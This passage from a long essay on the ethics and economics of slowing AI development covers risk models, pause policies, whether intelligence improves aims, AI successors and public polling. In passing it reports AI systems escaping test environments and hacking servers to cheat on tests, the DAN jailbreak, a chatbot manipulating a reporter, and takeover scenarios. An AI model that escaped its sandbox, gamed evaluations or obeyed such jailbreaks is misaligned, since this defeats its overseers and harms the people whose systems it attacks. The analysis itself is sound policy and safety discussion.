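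These percentages seem too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to treat a decade as a single period while measuring the value of life in single years of consumption, so it overvalues life relative to spending by a factor of about ten. At $10 million a life, with the model's other assumptions unchanged, any spending would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above about 2.5 per cent.

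Many estimates of the risk are higher than that, so very large spending could still be right. By the basic calculation, spending 1 per cent of one year's GDP, or $850 per person, is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.0085 percentage points. A government could apply that test to a safety programme without deciding how fast AI should advance.

### Growing out of danger

Jones treats growth as something we get by accepting risk, but growth might also reduce risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress could make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. Trammell is an economist. Aschenbrenner runs Situational Awareness, an investment firm that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in AI's progress.

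Their first argument is that getting through a dangerous period faster reduces the total risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which it has dangerous weapons but poor defences, with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10 per cent if that stage lasts 50 years and about 5 per cent if it lasts 25. Stopping in that stage would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain.

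Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Risk may therefore rise while a society is fairly poor and fall once it is rich. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility is above 1.

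One illustration of the model uses a curvature of 1.5, economic growth of 2 per cent a year and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years and then falls, which gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology at once would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. An extra one-off risk of about 1.1 per cent from moving so fast would cancel that gain.

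In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) takes this as a case against pauses in general and tells executives that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. The model gives much weaker support for racing to build frontier AI, for several reasons:

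- It speeds up all technology together. A race could speed up dangerous AI more than the defences against it.
- Some risks come from creating a technology, not from living with it. If each of ten new generations of AI models carries a one-off risk of 1 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent whether they take five years or twenty. Haste makes it worse if developers take less care with each one, and stopping early avoids the remaining risks.
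- The second argument assumes that governments respond sensibly as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent this.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these limits in the 2024 version. They add that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

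### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A government that wants to limit the speed of AI must do so knowing less than the companies it regulates. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule would then protect society best. In their model, people learn about a technology by using it on a larger scale and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The company is more eager to scale up than society should be, because it either captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

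They find that the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. "Best" here means that the rule gives society the highest guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much keener than society it is to scale up. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. If it goes slower, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society, which is less keen to scale up, should be cautious too.

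Other rules can match this guarantee, but when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would always still want to follow later. This favours a pace that can be revised over a permanent cap. Strong evidence of safety could still justify a very high speed limit. The model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and can enforce the limit.

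### Promising both safety and a short delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that the delay won't exceed a deadline. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research makes every later AI system safer, but nobody knows how productive that research is.

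Gan takes most of the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, and there is a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, about as long as a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling is just under 5 per cent a month.

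To meet that ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger of the final model nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research later needs only an eighth of the computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of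 the value in the first two years.

Gan doesn't compare that loss with the lives saved, but Jones's value of life allows a rough comparison. For someone with 40 years left to live, a cut in risk of about 0.3 percentage points would make up for losing even 13 per cent of their consumption for five years. Deaths from a one-year delay in medicine could raise the cut needed by up to 0.75 points if AI would otherwise end all deaths. The policy cuts the risk by 67 points, far more than the two combined. If the risk at full speed were only 1 per cent, the same policy would cut it by about 0.9 points and roughly break even.

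That comparison still assumes that safety research works. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because people live with dangerous models for longer. In one such example from Gan, strict limits on capability research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Safety knowledge may also become less useful as models improve. If half of it stops being useful and later research is three times as productive, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to about nine months in.

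### What the models leave out

Like Bostrom's averages, Jones's limits don't show who gets the benefits. In the one-step example at curvature 2, suppose everyone starts equal and all the new wealth goes to a tenth of the population. Even unlimited wealth for that tenth would raise the average value of a year only from 5 to 5.1, and the acceptable risk would fall from about 15 per cent to 2 per cent. Leaving out distribution therefore favours faster AI if a few people would get most of the gains, and slower AI if the gains would go mainly to the poor, who benefit more from each extra pound.

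Leaving future generations out of the calculation mostly favours speed, for the reasons Bostrom gave in 2003, unless turning down AI now would mean never having longer lives. The models also leave out consent, although some people would bear a risk of extinction they had refused and others would die because of a delay they had opposed.

Risks that the models leave out can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. Suppose that without AI there is a 5 per cent chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, kills everyone, and that AI would remove this danger. In the one-step example at curvature 2, the acceptable risk from AI then rises from 15 to about 19 per cent. Allowing for outcomes worse than extinction, which Bostrom's first formula also leaves out, would lower it.

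Most of these models also assume a single decision-maker or a regulator whom companies obey. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing companies and find that, once the market is large enough, the companies race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them. A society can therefore take more risk than any of Jones's limits allows without anyone having judged that risk worthwhile. Competition also makes slowing down harder than it looks in Gan's model, which represents the rival only as a deadline.

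The models include only AI's effects on people's consumption and survival. Someone who thinks that knowledge or intelligence is good in itself would add a benefit that the models leave out.

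## Whether more intelligence is good in itself and improves aims

People who say that more intelligence is good may mean that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, that cleverer beings tend to want better things, or that machines cleverer than people would make good successors to humanity. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, an astronomer can love knowledge for its own sake, think clever people are no kinder than anyone else, and hope that nothing ever replaces humans.

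### Knowledge for its own sake

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing something can by itself make a life better. Hedonists think only pleasure and freedom from suffering can do that. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, think a good life develops the abilities that make us human, including reason. Objective-list theorists think several things are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement.

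In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to compare two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure. In one, people understand the laws of nature far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this world was better.

Hedonists doubt that knowledge is good in itself. We find it hard to picture great understanding without also picturing the pleasure and useful inventions that usually come with it, so our preference for a world with more understanding may have little to do with knowledge itself. People who agree with Ross that knowledge is good in itself must explain why learning the number of pebbles on a beach hardly improves anyone's life. They usually answer that knowledge matters more when it explains more, as Darwin's theory explains both the shapes of orchids and the spread of drug-resistant bacteria.

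A hedonist would therefore want faster progress in mathematics only for its uses and for the fun mathematicians have. The other two theories give a further reason for speed. But on both, the value lies in somebody having the knowledge or using her mind to reach it, and machines now make discoveries that no person understands.

### Proofs that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge did not publish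 an ordinary paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says a written version would fill about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. People now know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone could explain why.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, Claude hasn't produced one. This is a reasonable view of what proofs are for, but it doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain.

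Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had objected to the way AI companies use famous problems to measure their models. Tao (2026), who signed their declaration, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the declaration treats solving a problem as a tool for understanding and a proxy for it. In the past, a solution usually brought a new idea, which other mathematicians then simplified, sometimes over decades, until undergraduates could learn it. The medallists fear that machines producing verdicts of "true" and "false" will destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop.

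Many mathematicians talked this way before AI could prove anything important. Boston Review quotes William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who said that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, thinks about his own mathematics without AI. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares mathematical ideas to children, whom he also wouldn't want AI to educate.

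Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that these objections will seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. He thinks interpreting an AI proof may also take many mathematicians working together. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, while much of Claude's proof may have been written without any person understanding it.

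The value of the unread proof depends on the theory of welfare. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. Even a hedonist may count that as a gain. An objective-list theorist can add that people know one more important fact, although they lack the explanation that would make it most worth knowing. A perfectionist may see a loss, because Claude has solved a problem on which people could have exercised their minds. Claude's own understanding might also count, but only if Claude has a mind that can understand things.

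The intrinsic value of knowledge is a weaker reason for fast AI development than the number of new theorems suggests. If understanding is what matters, the benefit can grow only as fast as people learn, and mathematicians would still have plenty to study during a year without new models. But better models might help people learn faster by finding shorter proofs and explaining them to anyone who asks.

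### A price for the answers

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he published the blog post *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. Curiosity was a central part of his answer. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

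He hoped a later model might prove the Riemann hypothesis and settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He hoped it might also find the quantum theory of gravity, determine what came before the Big Bang, and explain consciousness and why anything exists.

If the catastrophe is extinction, a 2 per cent risk means 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. Someone with 40 years left would lose 0.8 years on average, so Aaronson's figure implies that the answers are worth nearly ten months of everybody's life. The trade is worthwhile only if a life with the answers is at least about 2 per cent better than a life without them. Accepting it is not absurd, since many people spend far more than ten months studying things they will never use.

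But this calculation assumes that people would never find the answers without AI. If they would find them anyway in 20 years, someone with 40 years left would gain only 20 extra years of knowing them, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 1 per cent. It would halve again if AI had only an even chance of finding the answers. On an impersonal view, if humanity's future could last a billion years and slower research would find the answers within a thousand, the same 2 per cent improvement would justify a risk of only about two millionths of 1 per cent.

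The parameter is also an upper limit on the risk Aaronson would accept. One of his readers told him that nobody could reasonably put the danger from AI below 30 per cent. Even the 10 per cent that many experts give is five times his limit. At either estimate he could not favour going ahead for knowledge alone, though he still could for other reasons, such as medicine.

Some readers mistook the figure for Aaronson's estimate of the danger, so he gave an estimate in his next essay, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured proceeding "with extreme caution".

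By August 2026, AI was solving one open problem after another, and Aaronson was less sure that he wanted the answers. He wondered whether he would even want P versus NP solved if it meant destroying mathematics as something people do and pass on to curious children. In September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he endorsed the medallists' declaration. One of his reasons was safety. He worries that AI may not share our aims, so he wants people to keep understanding what it produces.

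His doubt makes sense if he valued finding things out as well as having the answers. Even his original bargain required that "we should all learn the answers", and a 60,000-page proof that almost nobody can read doesn't meet that condition.

### Whether cleverer beings want better things

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring better aims. In the standard example, a superintelligence's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It understands human morality well enough to deceive us, but this gives it no reason to pursue anything else. If greater intelligence did reliably improve aims, superintelligence would be much less dangerous, and its developers would need less time to make it safe.

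"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On this view, a mind can become more intelligent without becoming any kinder, just as someone walking due north gets no further east. Aaronson replies with what he calls the Pretty Large Angle Thesis. He accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible, but thinks it takes some effort to separate intelligence from good aims that far. If two roads met at 80 degrees, for instance, walking a mile along one would also take you about 300 yards in the direction of the other.

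Many defenders of the orthogonality thesis could agree with him about that, because they claim only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. But a tendency towards good aims may not be enough for safety. If nine in ten superintelligences turned out benevolent, building one would still carry a 10 per cent risk of getting one that wasn't.

In his main argument, Aaronson says he thinks education and knowledge have made people morally better by widening our sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. If goals and abilities were independent in practice, he says, nobody could regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better.

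Both things could be true, however, because education works on people who already care about somebody. A novel about a slave can extend a reader's sympathy to people she had never thought about, but a reader without any sympathy would learn only facts from it. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that evolution gave humans empathetic drives as well as competitive ones, while an AI system's basic drives depend on the people who build it.

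Aaronson also describes himself as "just enough of a moral realist" to think that a mind that sought wisdom wouldn't turn people into paperclips. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If they are right, a more intelligent mind should be better at discovering those truths, just as it would be better at discovering prime numbers. But it would also have to care about them. A con man may understand loneliness better than his victim's friends do and use that to empty her bank account. So the disagreement is about whether a mind can fully understand that something is wrong and still not care. A commenter on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* hoped that he was right about moral truth, but suspected that the Golden Rule is mostly a habit of mammals.

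### Nazis with doctorates

Aaronson tests his view against the Second World War. He grants that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says they were mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues. The Allies had most of the great scientists, and he thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted thoughtful people.

The historical record is more mixed than Aaronson suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned for the Nazis against "Jewish physics". More than half of the officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Judging the Nazi professors mediocre in hindsight also makes the claim hard to test. A better test would be whether educated Germans were less likely than others to join the party, but Aaronson offers no figures on that.

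His account of the Allied victory faces two further problems:

- Many of the scientists he lists were Jewish or had Jewish families, and fled because the Nazis persecuted them. That shows that cruelty can drive talent away, not that talent makes people kind.
- The Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, and it served Stalin.

Wernher von Braun's career counts against the view that intelligence leads people to choose good aims. He built rockets for Hitler with slave labour and later built the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. Aaronson concedes that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who spread nuclear weapons technology from Pakistan, had never learned how to make the weapons.

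The history of slavery and women's rights is better evidence for his view, but knowledge, wealth and the number of people who could read grew over those centuries, while natural intelligence probably changed very little. That history therefore supports the hope that more learning improves people's aims, but is weaker evidence of what would happen if raw ability increased a thousandfold.

Aaronson has since become more cautious. In 2025, commenting on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI system's goals were orthogonal to its abilities in any way that mattered in practice, but he was convinced that governments needed to be more careful. By September 2026, he thought Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes.

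### How more capable models behave

Models have become much more capable since 2023, so their conduct offers some evidence on whether more intelligence improves aims. In conversation, a more capable model behaved better than an earlier one. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and argued at length that his wife couldn't love him as it did. By August 2026, Aaronson was confiding in a newer model every day about painful memories. He found that it took his questions seriously, answered honestly and pushed back on his claims, usually correctly.

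In the same month he noted that several AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers to steal data. They seem to have done this to cheat on their tests, not to pursue goals of their own. That is mildly reassuring about their goals but not about how they pursue them, because a more intelligent system with the same goal can find more ways to cheat. The swarm that alarmed Amodei tried something similar.

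Neither trend isolates the effect of intelligence. Over those three years, developers trained their models to be pleasant and also began letting them act on their own for much longer. An old trick with ChatGPT is better evidence. Users could ask it to play an alter ego called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and it would explain why shoplifting is wonderful. A few sentences changed the values the model displayed but not its abilities, as someone who believed in orthogonality would expect.

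On the other hand, language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about right and wrong, so their aims may end up much closer to ours than those of a mind picked at random. Aaronson adds that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue any single goal, so the paperclip maker may be a poor guide to real systems. This is encouraging about one way of training AI, but it might not hold if the method changes.

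A fairer test would give models of different ability the same safety training and compare how often they cheat when cheating would benefit them and nobody seems to be watching. If the more capable models cheated less, that would support Aaronson's view. But if they only hid their cheating better, that would count against it, so the testers would need a way to detect hidden cheating.

Intelligence might also make aims more varied without improving them. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists moral principles that conscious superintelligences might follow and states his confidence in each. He has little confidence that morality rises with consciousness, partly because power corrupts. He has high confidence that superintelligences would vary more in their morals than humans do, with the best more moral than any person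 and the worst more malicious. He acknowledges having no empirical evidence for any of this. But if he is right about the variety, a higher moral average would offer little protection, because even one malicious superintelligence could do catastrophic harm.

### Horseshoe crabs and human beings

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence is good even for the species that has it. He judges this by survival, a measure that doesn't favour clever animals from the start. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and some bacteria have lasted for billions. The survivors of mass extinctions were mostly small animals that could eat many things or shelter underground, not those with the largest brains. Klotz also cites research that found larger-brained mammals at greater risk of extinction because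 they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

Klotz then argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy in nature that endangers the species using it, because the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results. He calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. He thinks machines with general intelligence would have the same problem even if they were perfectly aligned with human values. He wants people who build such machines to show that the risks are manageable, but he doesn't ask for a ban.

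Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because it sets a whole group of related species against a single one, humans. The vertebrate line that led to humans has lasted for more than 500 million years, while a typical mammal species survives for only about a million. At 300,000 years, humans are a young species, but that is not evidence that they will die out early. Klotz admits that we can't draw firm conclusions from so short a record, and that today's ancient lineages are the lucky ones that didn't die out.

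Intelligence may not be the only strategy that can backfire. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. Some geologists think the oxygen also set off an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria themselves.

The argument is even weaker when extended from animals to AI. Large brains endanger mammals partly by slowing reproduction, but a company can copy a model in minutes. No animal in an earlier mass extinction had general intelligence, so those extinctions don't show whether it helps a species survive. Klotz says the most compelling objection is that an intelligent species, unlike horseshoe crabs, could deflect an asteroid. He replies that humans have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to prevent them.

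This reply is the best part of his argument, and it doesn't depend on fossil evidence. Like Nielsen's point about an obedient system in the hands of a doomsday cult, it supports building defences first. It doesn't show that a world with less machine intelligence would last longer, since humans already have nuclear weapons and might need machine intelligence to help them survive.

### A worthy successor

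Some people would accept a future without humans if the machines that replaced them were good enough. Daniel Faggella hosts a series of interviews about how people should define and create a "worthy successor", including *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*, with Aaronson as the guest. In Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an accelerationist puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 per cent and says he is fine with that.

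The argument is that if happiness, understanding, beauty and love make life valuable, a valuable life doesn't require a human body. A machine civilisation might have much more of these things and keep them for longer, on planets where people could never live. Parents often hope that their children will surpass them, and humanity might hope the same of its machines.

As a clever child, Aaronson suffered from bullies and from schools that held him back. In 2023 he wrote that fearing an alien mind merely for being so clever seemed to him like taking the bullies' side. If humans and AI went to war, he didn't yet know which side he would be on, and he would at least like to hear the alien's case. But he acknowledged that a clever child doesn't threaten her classmates' lives, and he expected that Yudkowsky could easily list 30 such differences.

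The greatest difficulty is whether the machines would be conscious. If they felt nothing, a hedonist would say that their civilisation contained nothing of value, however brilliant its science. Most people with other theories of value would probably agree that knowledge and love require a conscious being to have them. Barnett's comparison between an AI future and a human one also depends on this question.

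Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious. The Bing chatbot said that it wanted to be human, but a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything. This uncertainty can reduce the expected value of the machines' future to zero, for example if there is an even chance that they would be conscious and, if they were, their lives would be equally likely to be as good as human lives or bad to the same degree.

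The chance that such machines could suffer also gives their makers a duty towards them. Klotz describes the view that creators would owe conscious AI something like what parents owe their children, and cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants to halt research that might create artificial consciousness until at least 2050. On this view, trying to make a worthy successor would be a serious moral risk.

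Many people would object to being replaced even by happy machines. A father may save his daughter first in a fire without thinking she is the best child in the world, and he isn't making a mistake. People may care about humanity in a similar way, because it includes their families, their languages and the projects they hope others will continue. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would go better if they took charge of us. He thought the question for any human who agreed with the aliens was whose side that person was on.

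Opponents of favouring humans answer that racists also favour their own kind. That comparison should worry anyone who would use humanity's interests to excuse tormenting conscious machines. But declining to create a rival species harms nobody who exists, and it is not prejudice to resist one that is trying to kill you. Favouring humans can therefore justify considerable caution about making successors without justifying cruelty to them once they exist.

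How the succession happens also matters. Nobody would have to die if people slowly chose to have fewer children or to become partly machine, but machines taking over by force would kill billions of people who had every reason to object. Van Belle is confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above ours, and doubts that it would feel any special duty to us as its makers.

Even someone who accepts the whole argument has little reason to hurry, because replacing humanity with the wrong successor could never be undone. A worthy successor would be just as worthy in 2100, and by then people might know whether machines can feel.

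### Work that nobody needs

In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson imagined that AI went right and kept improving until it could do almost any task as well as people or better, and asked, "What are we still for?" His daughter, then 11, liked writing fantasy stories, and he didn't know whether she would ever again write one better than the best AI could produce.

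The question already arises in mathematics. In September 2026, Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. *Varieties of Doom* puts "existential ennui", the feeling that one's social world has ended, in the outermost of seven layers of AI doom. A person can feel this even while AI makes everyone healthier and richer.

Losing a job can mean losing income, status and a sense of purpose. A government can replace the income. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* addresses the harder problem, the loss of purpose, by imagining a world where technology has met every practical need. Machines do the paid work, and people no longer have a practical reason to do most other things either. A pill keeps you as fit as exercise would, and a robot looks after your child better than you can.

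Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People would have pleasure and rich experiences. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves difficult goals, as a climber does by refusing to take the helicopter. Some tasks would still need a particular person because of a tradition, a promise or somebody's affection. For example, a child may want her father to read her a bedtime story even if a machine may do the voices better.

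Games support part of this reply, since people still play chess long after computers became unbeatable. Aaronson imagines that people may one day do mathematics in the same spirit. At a summer camp in 2026, he taught theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds who were very enthusiastic even though they understood that AI could already solve nearly all their puzzles. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, mathematicians describing what they value in their work talked about proof and the surprising importance of storytelling.

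But a climber can turn back whenever she likes, while a nurse can't stop working in the middle of a shift, because her patients need her. Some people find meaning in being needed like this. Bostrom's reply helps them less, except where the person who needs them wants them in particular.

Aaronson suggested in his talk that scarcity will keep human work special. He never wanted to frame an AI's poem, however good, because he could refresh the page and get a thousand others as good. A person has time to make only a few things, so her choice to make one means something. This is a good reason to value a friend's painting, though it might not support a whole profession of painters. The reason would also weaken if medicine let people live Bostrom's 1,400 years, and Aaronson acknowledges that humans may not always be mortal.

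Loss of purpose seems a weak reason to deny anyone a cure. The patient with motor neurone disease would presumably rather be idle in old age than not reach it, and people who found idleness unbearable could at least look for something to do. Loss of purpose is a better reason to be careful about the speed of change. Aaronson no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Someone who grows up after machines have taken over research can build a life around other things, but a student who has spent six years learning to do research may have built her life around being needed. A few more years would give her time to find another purpose, or at least let the next student choose knowing what was coming.

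## Who is entitled to make the choice

A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation if the patient agrees to it, because the patient is the one who may die. Nobody can accept the risk of superintelligence for themselves alone. If the patient with motor neurone disease could choose an early launch, she would also be choosing for her daughter and 8 billion other people, and if her daughter could choose a long delay, she would be choosing for her mother too. Even someone sure of all her facts and values would need some right to act on them when other people may die as a result.

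### Risks that people haven't agreed to

In a July 2026 speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN secretary-general António Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He was talking about AI in general, but the complaint is most serious when the danger is extinction. It is normally wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, and hardly anyone has consented to a company launching a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On this argument, the company wrongs people even if the average person can expect to gain, just as a surgeon wrongs a man by operating on him against his will, even if the operation adds ten years to his life.

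Without some limit, the argument would also forbid ambulances from running red lights, since pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk. Most people accept that risk because it is tiny and because anyone may need an ambulance one day. A risk anywhere near the 10 to 25 per cent that Amodei has given for a civilisation-scale catastrophe isn't tiny. Many people in poor countries might also face the danger long before they received the cures.

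People also need to know what they are agreeing to. At a parliamentary hearing in November, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI (transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies may have good reasons to keep some evidence from their rivals, but people who never heard the warnings can't have accepted the risk.

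Supporters of speed can make the same argument about delay. The patient hasn't agreed to the five-year slowdown that she may not survive, and neither have the others who would die waiting. Consent can't mean unanimous consent here, because if everyone affected had a veto, she could block the delay, her daughter could block the launch, and no policy would be permissible.

One advantage of delay is that the people who live through it can change their minds, while a failed launch leaves nobody alive to do so. This favours delays that expire unless somebody renews them, though an expiry date doesn't help people who die during the first delay.

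### Killing and letting die

Many people think killing someone is worse than letting her die. This might break the tie, because a launch creates a new danger, while a delay leaves the patient with a disease that nobody gave her.

Whether a delay counts as doing harm depends on who imposes it. A company that pauses its own work only withholds help, while a government that orders it to stop is more like the man who held back the lifeguard because bathers were in the boat's path. The distinction between doing harm and withholding help therefore supports a voluntary pause more strongly than a compulsory one. The government's justification for its order depends on how strong its evidence is that the danger is real.

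Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, think a death that AI inflicts is as bad as one that AI fails to prevent. Everyone else has to decide how much weight to give the distinction. Ruth, in the earlier example, opposed a five-year delay because it would save an expected 80 million people and lose 155 million. If she thought deaths inflicted by AI were twice as bad, the 80 million would count as 160 million, and she would narrowly support the delay.

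The same doubling would halve the cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay, from 0.75 to 0.375 percentage points if AI would otherwise end all deaths. A tenfold weight would lower it to 0.075. A moderate weight can therefore decide a close case, but it can't replace an estimate of the risk, because no weight would justify a delay that did nothing for safety.

### What the public wants

A society that can't get everyone's agreement usually settles for a majority's. Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports most of the survey's figures. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt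 US companies* gives the results of a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | The speed of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
| AP-NORC | Government keeping AI under human control | About 80% call it "extremely" or "very" important |
| AP-NORC | Government promoting innovation | About 50% call it "extremely" or "very" important |
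| AP-NORC | Government competing with China | Slightly fewer than for innovation |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Slowing AI development | 55% say it would be good |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Companies' efforts to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't done enough |

These results show a clear preference for caution, but not always for delay. At least 18 per cent of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll must worry that companies haven't done enough, even though they didn't say slower AI would be good. Some of them may want stricter rules without slower development. In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI but not to stop it.

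Answers also depend on which effect of AI people have in mind. CBS News found people optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. AP-NORC found about as much support for protecting workers as for human control. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Someone like him might say AI is moving too fast without thinking of extinction. A pause in frontier models might not help him, since specialised AI can drive a truck.

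People's answers to questions about extinction also depend on the details they are given. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, many more participants found extinction uniquely bad when they were told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future.

None of the questions in the table mentions a drawback of slower AI, so people can call both human control and cures very important. A pollster could learn more by asking one part of a sample whether the government should delay AI by five years to cut the chance of extinction from 6 to 5 per cent. A second part would get the same question but would also be told that some cures would arrive five years later. The difference between the two groups' answers would give a rough idea of how much the cures matter to people. A third group could be told about jobs instead.

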